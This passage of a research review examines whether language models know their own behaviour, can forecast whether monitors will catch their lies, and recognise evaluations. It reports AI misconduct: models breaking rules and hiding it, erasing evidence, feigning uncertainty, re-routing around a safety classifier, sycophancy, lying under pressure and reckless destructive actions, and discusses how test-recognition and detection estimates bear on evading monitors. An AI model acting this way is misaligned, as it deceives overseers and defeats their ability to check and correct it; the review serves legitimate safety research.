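Researchers gave models short prompts, such as continuing the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and asked them in a separate conversation what the second character of their answer would be. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first they were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new kinds of prompt.

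| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, by 17 points for Llama and 13 for GPT-4o. A difference in general ability alone doesn't explain this, because it would have favoured the same model in both comparisons. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

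Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by self-simulation. It works out internally what it would say, then identifies the second character of that answer. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would switch its answer when asked "Are you sure?", the question most like deception. It was correct 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour.

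A later objection is that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, so a model's advantage in predicting itself may come only from being most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports the same conclusion for judgements about language. Even if the objection is right, a model would still be the best available predictor of itself. But a very similar model might do nearly as well, so the model's self-knowledge would hardly be private.

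### Asking about "you" and asking about anyone

The largest test of what models know about their own behaviour had mostly negative results. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations covering sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure and other behaviour. It tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the leading models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

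Every evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user insisted on a wrong one. They then compared fifteen ways of predicting these rates, scoring each by the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A method can therefore score well by predicting which conditions have higher rates, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall.

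| What the predictor had | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (average of other models' self-reports) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 reading the same record) |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (average of other models' answers about themselves) |
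| Other models' measured behaviour | | | +0.53 |

The middle column is the generic-subject control, in which the model gets the same information and nearly the same question, but about "capable AI agents in general". If a model knew something particular about itself, it should do worse on this generic question than on the question about itself. When the model could see the exact items, it did 0.03 worse on the question about itself, with a 95 percent interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better. Any average benefit from asking about the self is therefore likely to be very small.

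Low correlations can also come from poor measurement, so Blandfort and Pawar calculated a noise ceiling, the score that a perfect predictor would get. Suppose a model's true rates of giving in are around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 11 points between subjects. With 20 questions per subject, chance adds about the same amount of variation. Only half of the variance in the measured rates is then real, so a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71. The researchers excluded cases with a ceiling below 0.71. As a share of the ceiling, the median score with the exact items was 0.27 for questions about the self and 0.36 for questions about agents in general, so noise doesn't explain the weak results.

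Another possibility is that all models behave alike, which would leave nothing about any one of them to know. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average rates, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the share of reliable variation specific to that model is roughly

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

The model-specific share was about 0.04 on a test of factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard. It was 0.76 on demographic bias, so a model had much more to know about itself in particular. But models shown the exact test items scored +0.26 on demographic bias whether the question was about themselves or about agents in general.

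Averaging other models' answers cancels individual errors, which gives the average an unfair advantage in what looks like the most damaging comparison. A fairer comparison tests whether a single model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. The answers correlated +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

When models are given only a description, they score higher on the question about agents in general than on the question about themselves, but this lead seems to depend on wording. The description addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about agents in general. When the researchers rewrote the description without "you", the six smaller models scored +0.07 on themselves and +0.06 on agents in general. Asking about agents in general therefore does not noticeably lower scores, but it may not raise them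 either.

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave lower estimates when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent. The difference was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were given a description, and 0.09 when they were given the exact items. In the wording experiment, 72 percent of answers to the original self question were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when only the subject of the final question changed. The models seem to have answered "would you?" with their policy and "would a typical assistant?" with a frequency. The comparison of levels was added after the main results were in, but the gap is large and appears on all six evaluations.

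The evaluation of lying under pressure is the closest to deception. Given the exact items, models scored +0.20 for themselves and +0.37 for agents in general, while other models' measured lying rates scored +0.73. The first two figures are uncertain because each model had only nine conditions. Still, other models' lying rates predicted when a particular model would lie much better than asking that model did.

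Blandfort and Pawar can't fully determine whether the poor self-reports came from ignorance or deliberate misreporting. They tried several ways of making an embarrassing answer easier to give, but none worked across models. They also found no clear improvement in the leading models. The estimated gain in self-report was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a useful gain.

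### An observer that shares the model's weights

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which trained Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B to act as an observer in addition to its usual role as an assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person. Both roles run on the same weights, so the observer can use whatever the network computes when it produces the assistant's replies. The assistant never sees the observer's answers.

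In about 25,000 training examples, the observer had to predict something about a reply before the assistant gave it. In another 25,000, it had to explain a reply shaped by a hidden instruction, such as an order to sound like a disappointed museum educator. The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct it hadn't trained on: adopting a user's moral opinion, giving wrong answers to someone who claims to be making a weapon, cheating on coding tasks, claiming to be human or to have run code that never ran, and shifting a numerical estimate because of irrelevant stakes.

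| Who judged the assistant's conduct | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| The untrained model, reading the transcript as an outsider | 0.793 |
| The untrained assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, an outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
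| Nemotron 3 Super, an outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The last two rows are the evidence for privileged access. Both outside models are larger than Qwen and learned from the same examples about Qwen, but they did far worse at judging it. If the observer had only learned general patterns from the examples, the outside models should have been able to learn those patterns too.

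In one of the moral dilemmas, a user asks whether it was wrong not to tip for a takeaway meal, adds that they think it was, and gets a one-word "yes". The observer has to say whether the answer would have been different if the user hadn't given an opinion. The one-word answer gives an outsider almost no evidence, but the observer may be able to, in effect, consider the dilemma again without the user's opinion. The observer's AUROC on these cases was 0.863. Inkling-Small's never exceeded 0.64, and GLM-5.3's reached about 0.70 on a smaller set.

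But the gap between 0.907 and 0.684 probably overstates the effect of sharing weights. On the false claims about being human or running code, the trained outside models were close to guessing, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.63. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on the same cases with no special training, so an outside model can recognise them. The training or the answer format may have suited the trained outside models badly. Inkling-Small's overall figure is also uncertain, since the paper's detailed results for it peak at 0.663. The observer leads GLM-5.3 by only 0.08, and some of that lead must come from the observer's training.

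The observer also had no advantage on the test most similar to knowingly saying something false. When the assistant changed its answer to a science question because the user mentioned a weapon, Inkling-Small detected this with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on a training setting, compared with 0.81 for the observer. There were only 146 cases, so the two may be equally good. An observer that can answer the science question correctly can also recognize a wrong answer, which is good evidence of a lie by itself.

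Without training, sharing weights with the assistant didn't help the observer much. The untrained Qwen judged its own transcripts slightly less well than GLM-5.3 did. The paper also leaves open whether the observer reads the assistant's internal state or has just become very good at modelling its behaviour.

### How far the two results conflict

Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked models without special training how often they would do something across many situations. The observer was trained, and it judged what had happened in one transcript at a time. A model could be good at judging single transcripts but bad at estimating how often it does something, just as a person may know why she snapped at a colleague this morning without knowing how often she snaps at people.

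Blandfort and Pawar's training experiment supports this. When they gave Llama 3.3 70B the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used, its accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 46 to 74 percent, but its self-reports about rates hardly changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. They tentatively suggest that the network already contains information about its next response when it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. This wouldn't work for a rate across many situations, because the rate isn't present in any single run.

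This can't be the whole explanation. When models saw the exact test items, they predicted their behaviour on one item at a time, and the researchers averaged the answers. Each model could therefore have simulated itself on each item, but the models still predicted their own behaviour no better than that of agents in general. Training seems to matter as well, perhaps because untrained models don't use information they have.

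Training doesn't reliably produce privileged access either. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained three open models to answer questions such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. All three improved, but after training, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. A clear advantage in predicting one's own behaviour appeared only for another pair of models, on one type of question. Trained reports can also be confidently wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* examined an earlier add-on that makes models describe behaviour that training has hidden in them. In the cases where it almost never found the right behaviour, it described a wrong one more than 95 percent of the time.

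There is some sign that, even without special training, a model can predict its own immediate responses better than another model can. The introspective oversight study used 489 multiple-choice questions about what Qwen would say next, such as how its reply would open. The untrained Qwen was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for GLM-5.3. The trained observer reached 63 percent.

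Like the observer's task, estimating whether a lie escapes detection concerns a single act, which favours the model. But the answer depends on someone else's judgment, which the model can't learn by introspection alone. So its advantage over outsiders is probably small after it has written the lie, and larger beforehand, when it has to predict its own words. No experiment has tested this.

### Two controls for a detection test

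One way to show privileged access is to design a task that nobody could pass without it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) attempts this by asking models to control their internal activity in ways that ordinary choices of wording can't achieve. A detection test can't be designed this way because general knowledge of readers and monitors will always help, so it needs comparisons that show how much of the score that knowledge explains.

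To apply the generic-subject control here, the tester shows the model its lie in a fresh conversation and asks how likely the monitor is to flag it. In another fresh conversation, she presents the same lie as another AI agent's and asks the same question. Both versions should avoid "you" before the question, since Blandfort and Pawar found that this wording can change the result. She should then compare two things separately: how well the estimates rank caught lies above missed ones, measured by AUROC, and how close the average estimate is to the actual catch rate. Suppose the monitor catches 40 percent of the lies, and the model's average estimate is 0.25 for its own lies and 0.40 for another agent's, with an AUROC of 0.70 both times. The model then has no extra knowledge of which of its own lies get caught, and presenting them as its own only makes it underestimate the catch rate. Self-attribution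 bias could produce this pattern.

However, equal scores wouldn't prove that the model lacks privileged access, because a model asked about "another agent's" lie may draw on its own sense of why the lie is weak. Blandfort and Pawar found some evidence of a similar effect when they showed models the exact items of a knowledge test and asked how a different, named model would do. The predictions matched the answering model's own performance (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21), apparently because reading the questions led the model to try answering them, which influenced its prediction.

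Comparing a model's forecasts with an outside model's can show whether it knows something about itself in particular, because the outside model has no access to the liar's internal processing. The outside model should forecast the same monitor's verdicts on the same lies, once with limited evidence and once with the full record. For example, a monitor might read a coding agent's message together with the test log. An outside model that sees only the message might have an AUROC of 0.62, and one that sees the agent's whole record, including the log and any written reasoning, might reach 0.75. If the agent itself scores 0.76, nearly all of its apparent insight comes from text that the outside model could also read.

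A higher score for the agent could still mean only that it is a better forecaster, so the test should run in both directions, as Binder and colleagues' did. Let $S_{XY}$ be the AUROC of model $X$'s forecasts for model $Y$'s lies. Then

$$\text{own-model advantage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})\right]$$

Suppose $A$ scores 0.78 on its own lies and $B$ scores 0.74 on them, while on $B$'s lies $A$ scores 0.70 and $B$ scores 0.66. $A$ leads by 0.04 on both sets, so the advantage is zero. Its lead on its own lies is then no evidence of self-knowledge, because $A$ is better at predicting the monitor's verdicts whoever told the lie. This can easily happen if $A$ and the monitor come from the same company, since a model may anticipate a related model's verdicts just by forming its own.

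These comparisons work only if the outside models are competent. The oversight study's trained outside models failed on cases that an untrained model found easy, so almost any agent would look introspective next to them. A tester can avoid this by using several outside models, both trained and untrained, and comparing the agent with the best of them. One should be a close relative of the agent's model, because if it does almost as well as the agent, similarity is a more likely explanation than introspection.

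In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the best predictor was other models' measured behaviour. The equivalent here is the rate at which the monitor catches other models' lies of the same kind, which is the easiest baseline to use because it doesn't require questioning any model. If an agent's estimates can't predict detection better than that rate does, the agent may know a good deal about the monitor, but it hasn't shown that it knows anything about its own lie.

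## Recognising a test and knowing one has been caught

A coding agent working for a company called Example Corp might well suspect that it is being tested if it opens a file explaining how to switch off the audit log. Research on evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise such a test, provides much of the evidence that models infer facts about their audience from context.

Evaluation awareness is a judgement about the setting, which is different from estimating whether a particular act will be detected. If an agent falsely tells its user that it has backed up the database, recognising a test lets it infer that somebody will probably read the message, but not whether that reader will look in the backup folder and find it empty.

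Recognising a test can still distort a detection estimate, because the model may assume that the monitor reads everything in a test. Let $t$ be the probability the model gives to being in a test, $r$ the share of ordinary work it thinks the monitor reads, and $k$ the chance that the monitor flags the lie if it reads it. The model's detection estimate is then

$$p = k\,[\,t + (1-t)\,r\,]$$

With $k = 0.6$ and $r = 0.2$, the estimate is 0.12 if the model is sure the work is real, 0.36 if it thinks a test and real work are equally likely, and 0.60 if it is sure of a test. The lie is equally convincing in all three cases. If the monitor reads everything, 0.12 is far too low, and if it reads only a fifth of the transcripts, 0.60 is far too high, even though the model has judged its lie correctly both times.

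### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The real ones included chatbot conversations and coding sessions that users had made public. A model acting as judge read each transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the transcript's main purpose was to get something useful done or to evaluate the model in it. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

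All twelve judges distinguished evaluations from real use better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, at 0.89, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.83. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.76. The newest model in each of the three families scored highest, so the stronger models released since then may do even better.

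Part of the AUROC could come from the mix of chats and agent sessions. Chats make up 76 percent of the evaluations but 56 percent of the real transcripts. A judge that called every chat an evaluation and every agent session real would have an AUROC of 0.60 without recognising tests at all.

The model that wrote the assistant's side of a transcript also affected the scores. In a separate experiment, six models each judged real conversations produced by all six. The model that produced a conversation accounted for 11.25 percent of the variance in the scores, although it should have made no difference because every conversation was real. All six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with new ones written by the judge didn't remove the effect.

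The judges also gave these real conversations average scores of about 0.5, so they called them evaluations about half the time. A model may therefore raise its estimate of the chance that it has been caught because it mistakes real work for a test.

A tester should compare caught lies only with missed lies by the same model, just as they shouldn't pool different kinds of lies. If a test pools lies from several models, and the monitor catches one model's lies more often than another's, a forecaster that recognises only each model's style will score above chance.

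The wording of the questions mattered too. For each judge, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to test every combination of up to five questions from a list of twenty, and kept the best combination. One question was in the best set for five of six judges but was no better than chance for GPT-5.4. Using a fixed set that earlier researchers had chosen for GPT-4.1 lowered some judges' AUROC by up to 0.08.

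Even a single model can give very different answers to questions that seem similar. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind tasks from a coding benchmark and a professional-work benchmark, it almost never identified an evaluation. When they asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it nearly always did. Both answers are defensible, since people can build a benchmark from practical tasks.

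"Will the monitor flag this message?" and "Will anyone notice that this is false?" could diverge in the same way. A tester should try several wordings on each model, choose among them using one set of lies, and score the chosen wording on another set. The second set matters because twenty questions give 21,699 combinations of up to five, and with only a few dozen caught lies, the best combination could easily score well by luck.

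Asking a model about a test may also make it more suspicious. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it stays the same if the question raises every score equally. Signed error would change, so if the question raises a model's estimate of its monitor's ability, the model could appear to have overestimated the monitor before it was asked.

### Recognising a test or recognising its format

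Some apparent awareness of being tested is only sensitivity to a prompt's format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models and found that 24 could tell evaluation chats from real ones better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in an earlier study. The best AUROC fell to 0.62 on prompts that varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some evaluation prompts looked like casual chat.

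Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.68 to 0.51, which is close to chance. It had evidently learned what a benchmark looks like, because it correctly classified more than 90 percent of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the real requests in that format. A model like this might judge a lie more likely to be detected in a neatly numbered answer than the same lie in a chatty one.

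Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures related to evaluation awareness across the models, including how well a model recognised tests, how clearly its internal activity distinguished tests from real use, and how much rewriting the prompts changed its answers. Only one of the fifteen correlations between measures was significant. They conclude that whether a model recognises a test, whether it acts on that recognition, and how easily researchers can shift its awareness are largely separate.

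The evidence for complete separation is weaker than that conclusion suggests. With between 32 and 36 models, a correlation has to be about 0.34 or stronger to be significant, so the study could have missed weaker links. The one significant correlation was also strong, at −0.79. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their behaviour less when the researchers reframed harmful requests, for example as hypothetical. One would expect the opposite if recognising a test were what made models change their behaviour.

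### Spoken and unspoken awareness

Developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a possible test in its written reasoning. This is called spoken, or verbalised, awareness. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one way to study this, using a model researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. They looked for type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds. If the model adds them without mentioning a test, it may still have recognised one.

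Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models said about being tested with their internal activity. They built a detector for that activity from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an evaluator. In every model, the detector could distinguish real conversations from questions in MASK, the honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of the network. The models rarely said they were being tested, though. GPT-5.4 found at least a weak sign of spoken awareness in 0.17 to 6.1 percent of answers to MASK questions, depending on the model.

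The internal scores barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with a correlation of at most 0.19 in any model at any layer. But so few answers mentioned a test that the correlation couldn't have been very high. If each answer counts separately, even a perfect relation would give a rank correlation of only about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often and 0.07 for the one that did so least. The comparison also used only MASK questions, so the detector had to rank test questions against each other, which is harder than separating tests from conversations.

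A better reason to doubt the connection is that randomly chosen directions in the models' internal activity did about as well, and in four of the six models slightly better. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activity of four models towards the "evaluator" side, those models spoke about tests more, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The internal signal can influence what a model says, even if it doesn't normally predict it. So in a test of detection estimates, a model's silence about its monitor doesn't show that it has no view on being caught.

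How often a model appears to recognise a test depends heavily on how recognition is measured. The post *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, mentions being tested about 21 percent of the time. When asked to compare a test with a real transcript, the model can pick out the test 79 percent of the time.

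Those figures need correction. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research. Its spoken awareness was 26.3 percent, and the figure near 21 percent belongs to the previous model, Opus 4.7. The 79 percent is how accurately Opus 4.8 told real data from synthetic versions of the same tasks. The institute's summary doesn't mention showing the model the real and synthetic versions side by side.

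| Measure | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test, ordinary sabotage evaluation | 21.7% | 26.3% |
| Mentions a test, after the institute inserted the start of a sabotage attempt | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Correctly tells real data from synthetic versions, when asked | 68% | 79% |

Between the two models, spoken awareness rose in one evaluation and fell in the other, while the ability to recognise synthetic data when asked improved. The rates of spoken awareness come only from tests, so they don't show how often the models mention a test during real work. The 79 percent accounts for both kinds of mistake.

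Whether the model saw transcripts in pairs also affects what 79 percent means. If it scored 79 percent judging them one at a time, with equal numbers of each kind and no bias, the usual bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory imply that it would be right about 87 percent of the time with pairs. Comparing two transcripts is easier than judging one alone, so a detection estimate from a choice between two lies isn't directly comparable with one from a yes-or-no question.

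Anthropic ran its own test, adding a question to the end of a conversation that asked Opus 4.8 how likely it was that everything so far was a synthetic evaluation. The model easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones. It had more trouble when a session was mostly real work by Anthropic's staff with a few synthetic turns added. Its AUROC was worse when the transcript was quoted in a new prompt than when the question was asked within the conversation, and it was also worse when the model had to answer immediately without reasoning. Where the question was asked also mattered when models rated their own work.

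Anthropic also looked for unspoken thoughts about grading in tens of thousands of episodes sampled from Opus 4.8's training, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5 percent of the episodes, the descriptions suggested that the model was considering a grader although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the tool to give precise rates. A model that thinks about what a grader wants is closer to estimating whether it will be caught than one that only notices a test, but it may still have no view on whether the grader will see through a particular answer.

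Later documents give further reasons not to rely on what models say. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded were significant in Claude Mythos 5 and "not always verbalized". In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Such a model could avoid mentioning a test, although the ability doesn't show that it does.

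OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming from oversight gaming. Metagaming is any written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It becomes oversight gaming only if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation is supposed to show. An agent that writes "someone may check this" and then does honest work is metagaming but not oversight gaming. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

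### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Researchers disagree about whether models behave much differently when they say they are being tested. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in open reasoning models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that inserting or removing such remarks in the models' reasoning had at most a small effect on their answers.

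The same paper also cites contrary evidence from Schoen and co-workers, who found that inserting or removing reasoning about a test changed how often models took covert actions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores.

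These results may be compatible. The most obvious tests may contain the most obviously harmful requests, which a model would refuse anyway, so the link between saying it is being tested and refusing needn't be causal. Inserting a remark avoids that problem, but the remark may not change what the model believes. Believing it is being watched may also affect a model's covert actions more than its answers to questions, because it has a reason to hide those actions.

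Changing a model's internal activity should test its beliefs more directly, but those results conflict as well. Anthropic weakened three internal patterns related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 and found moderate increases in misbehaviour, including unprompted deception. Weakening most of the unrelated patterns it used for comparison, such as the difference between a train arriving and leaving, increased misbehaviour by a smaller amount. Weakening the patterns also made the model's output worse, so some of the misbehaviour may have come from general damage. Nayan and colleagues found the opposite effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with harmful requests more often when they pushed its activity towards "evaluation".

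Telling models about a test gives no clearer answer. Nayan and colleagues told 35 models either that a harmful request concerned a real situation or that a grader would assess the response. Average compliance fell by 5.8 percentage points when models were told the situation was real and by 4.8 when they were told about the grader. Since mentioning a grader had no more effect, it would be wrong to attribute the fall to a fear of being caught.

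The post about Opus 4.8 argues that even a slight suspicion could matter, because a 1 percent chance of being caught might be enough to make misbehaviour not worth it. But if success earns one point, a 1 percent chance of being caught outweighs it only if the penalty is more than 99 points. Severe punishment could make that realistic, but the model would also have to weigh the penalty, and most of the models in the earlier betting experiment kept answering difficult questions when a mistake lost them 100 points. The post suggests that suspicion may work without explicit calculation, as when people feel uneasy walking alone in the dark. In that case, the model could behave differently without being able to report how likely it thought detection was.

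### Checking whether test recognition distorts the estimates

A tester can compare how likely a model thinks it is to be caught in conversations it believes are tests and in those it believes are real work. After each lie, she makes two copies of the conversation. She asks in one how likely the monitor is to flag the lie, and in the other how likely the conversation is to be a test. Using separate copies keeps each question from influencing the answer to the other. She then groups the lies by the model's answers to the second question rather than by how she designed the scenario, because the model may not have believed a scenario meant to look real.

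Suppose the model believes that 50 of its 100 lies are part of a test and the other 50 are part of real work. In each group, the monitor catches 15 of the 25 riskier lies and 5 of the 25 safer ones. The model estimates the chance of being caught at 0.9 for riskier lies and 0.5 for safer ones in apparent tests, and at 0.5 and 0.1 in apparently real work.

| Lies | Actual catch rate | Average estimate | Signed error | AUROC |
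|---|---|---|---|---|
| In apparent tests | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 | 0.71 |
| In apparently real work | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.71 |
| All together | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.66 |

The pooled estimates suggest that the model overestimates its monitor. But it underestimates the monitor in work it believes to be real, where believing it can get away with something would do the most damage. Pooling the groups also hides some of the model's ability to distinguish risky lies from safe ones.

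Pooling lies from apparent tests with other lies can also inflate a model's score, as pooling different kinds of lies can. If the monitor catches more of the lies in apparent tests, a model can score above chance overall just by giving a higher estimate of being caught whenever it suspects a test.

It may be difficult to find enough cases that a model takes to be real. On a subset of the benchmarks in EvalDetectBench, the average score from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was above 0.83, so a set of laboratory scenarios could include almost no such cases. Starting from real work sessions, as Anthropic did, would help.

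The two groups may also contain different kinds of lies, since an artificial scene may lead a model to tell a cruder one. The tester can reduce this problem by placing the same lie in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, keeping the monitor and the evidence available to it the same. She should vary the format separately, so that a numbered list isn't mistaken for evidence of a test. Kaplan made a simpler comparison in a study of how fine-tuning changes models' behaviour. Behaviour changed no less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, though Kaplan couldn't rule out an influence from test recognition.

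Finally, the tester can ask a separate copy of the model how likely the monitor is to flag the lie if it reads the whole transcript. This asks for $k$ directly, so the copy doesn't have to guess whether anyone is reading. If the estimates no longer differ between apparent tests and apparently real work, the model had probably assumed that tests get more attention. If they still differ, even for identical lies, the model may expect monitors to be stricter in tests, and the tester should use the estimates from apparently real work to judge what the model would expect outside the laboratory.

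## What internal activity shows about concern with suspicion

Asking a model questions or offering it bets works only if the model cooperates. Reading the network's internal activity does not require its cooperation, at least in principle, because the activity is there whatever the model reports.

Anthropic has found internal activity linked to hiding things and avoiding suspicion in models that were breaking rules. This is good evidence that a model can represent what would look suspicious, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether anyone has noticed.

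### Two ways to read a network

For every word or piece of a word that a model processes, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. One way to make sense of an activation is to break it into patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large stock of patterns $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation $h$ from a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

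Here $b$ is a constant and $f_i$ is how strongly pattern $i$ is active. At any one moment, $f_i$ is zero for nearly all patterns. The patterns come without names, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts in which it is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to write. A pattern that is strongest in passages about spies and forged receipts might get the label "concealment".

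The other way is to translate the activation into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ the average one, the score is

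$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The translators' reconstructions scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The text therefore misses 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. If a model does estimate whether it has been detected, nobody knows whether the text would capture that estimate.

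### The cover-ups in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used both methods in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners for defensive security work. Early versions sometimes broke rules to finish a task, usually without hiding it. In "a few rare cases", though, the model broke a rule and then obscured what it had done. The card gives no rate in its account of these cases. It examines two, both from coding sessions inside the company. Anthropic reports that it has not observed the behaviour in the final version, which is reassuring, but it could have missed cover-ups that succeeded.

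In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a workaround, which it described as "sneaky", and arranged for the evidence to disappear afterwards. It gave a harmless reason for the clean-up, which Anthropic accepts was technically plausible. But patterns labelled as strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time, and the translator produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

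The other case is more useful here. The model had to estimate a quantity, and its instructions barred it from using the records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it saw the answer by accident. It submitted that figure without disclosing this, and claimed to be less certain than it was so that the result wouldn't look too accurate. Patterns linked to avoiding suspicion were active as it chose how much uncertainty to claim. No worrying pattern had been active during the search that exposed the answer, so these patterns weren't active throughout the task.

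Here the model's behaviour supports the labels. Claiming extra uncertainty did not help with the task and makes sense only as a way to influence what a reader would think. The model also wrote in its reasoning that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight", so it had evidently represented how an honest answer would look and how its own might differ.

However, the internal readings added little, because anyone reading the model's reasoning could have seen its concern with appearances. A pattern linked to suspicion might well have been active just because the model was writing about looking suspicious.

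In a third case, the card also reports whether the attempt was caught. A safety classifier, a program that checks what the model is about to do, blocked part of a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to get the same result another way. Patterns for evasion and secrecy became active, although the model's text didn't mention either. The classifier caught the second attempt too, and the model gave up. The secrecy patterns were active during this failed attempt, but they don't show whether the model had expected it to succeed.

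### Later models

The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's internal analyses indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive while taking them. A model can know that it is breaking a rule without having any view about whether it is being watched.

The same card measured the model's awareness of a grader, including awareness it did not put into words. This awareness increased during training, differed between kinds of coding task and was lower in deployment. When Anthropic weakened the related internal activity, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. The model may have been writing partly for a grader, which it could do without any belief about what the grader would miss.

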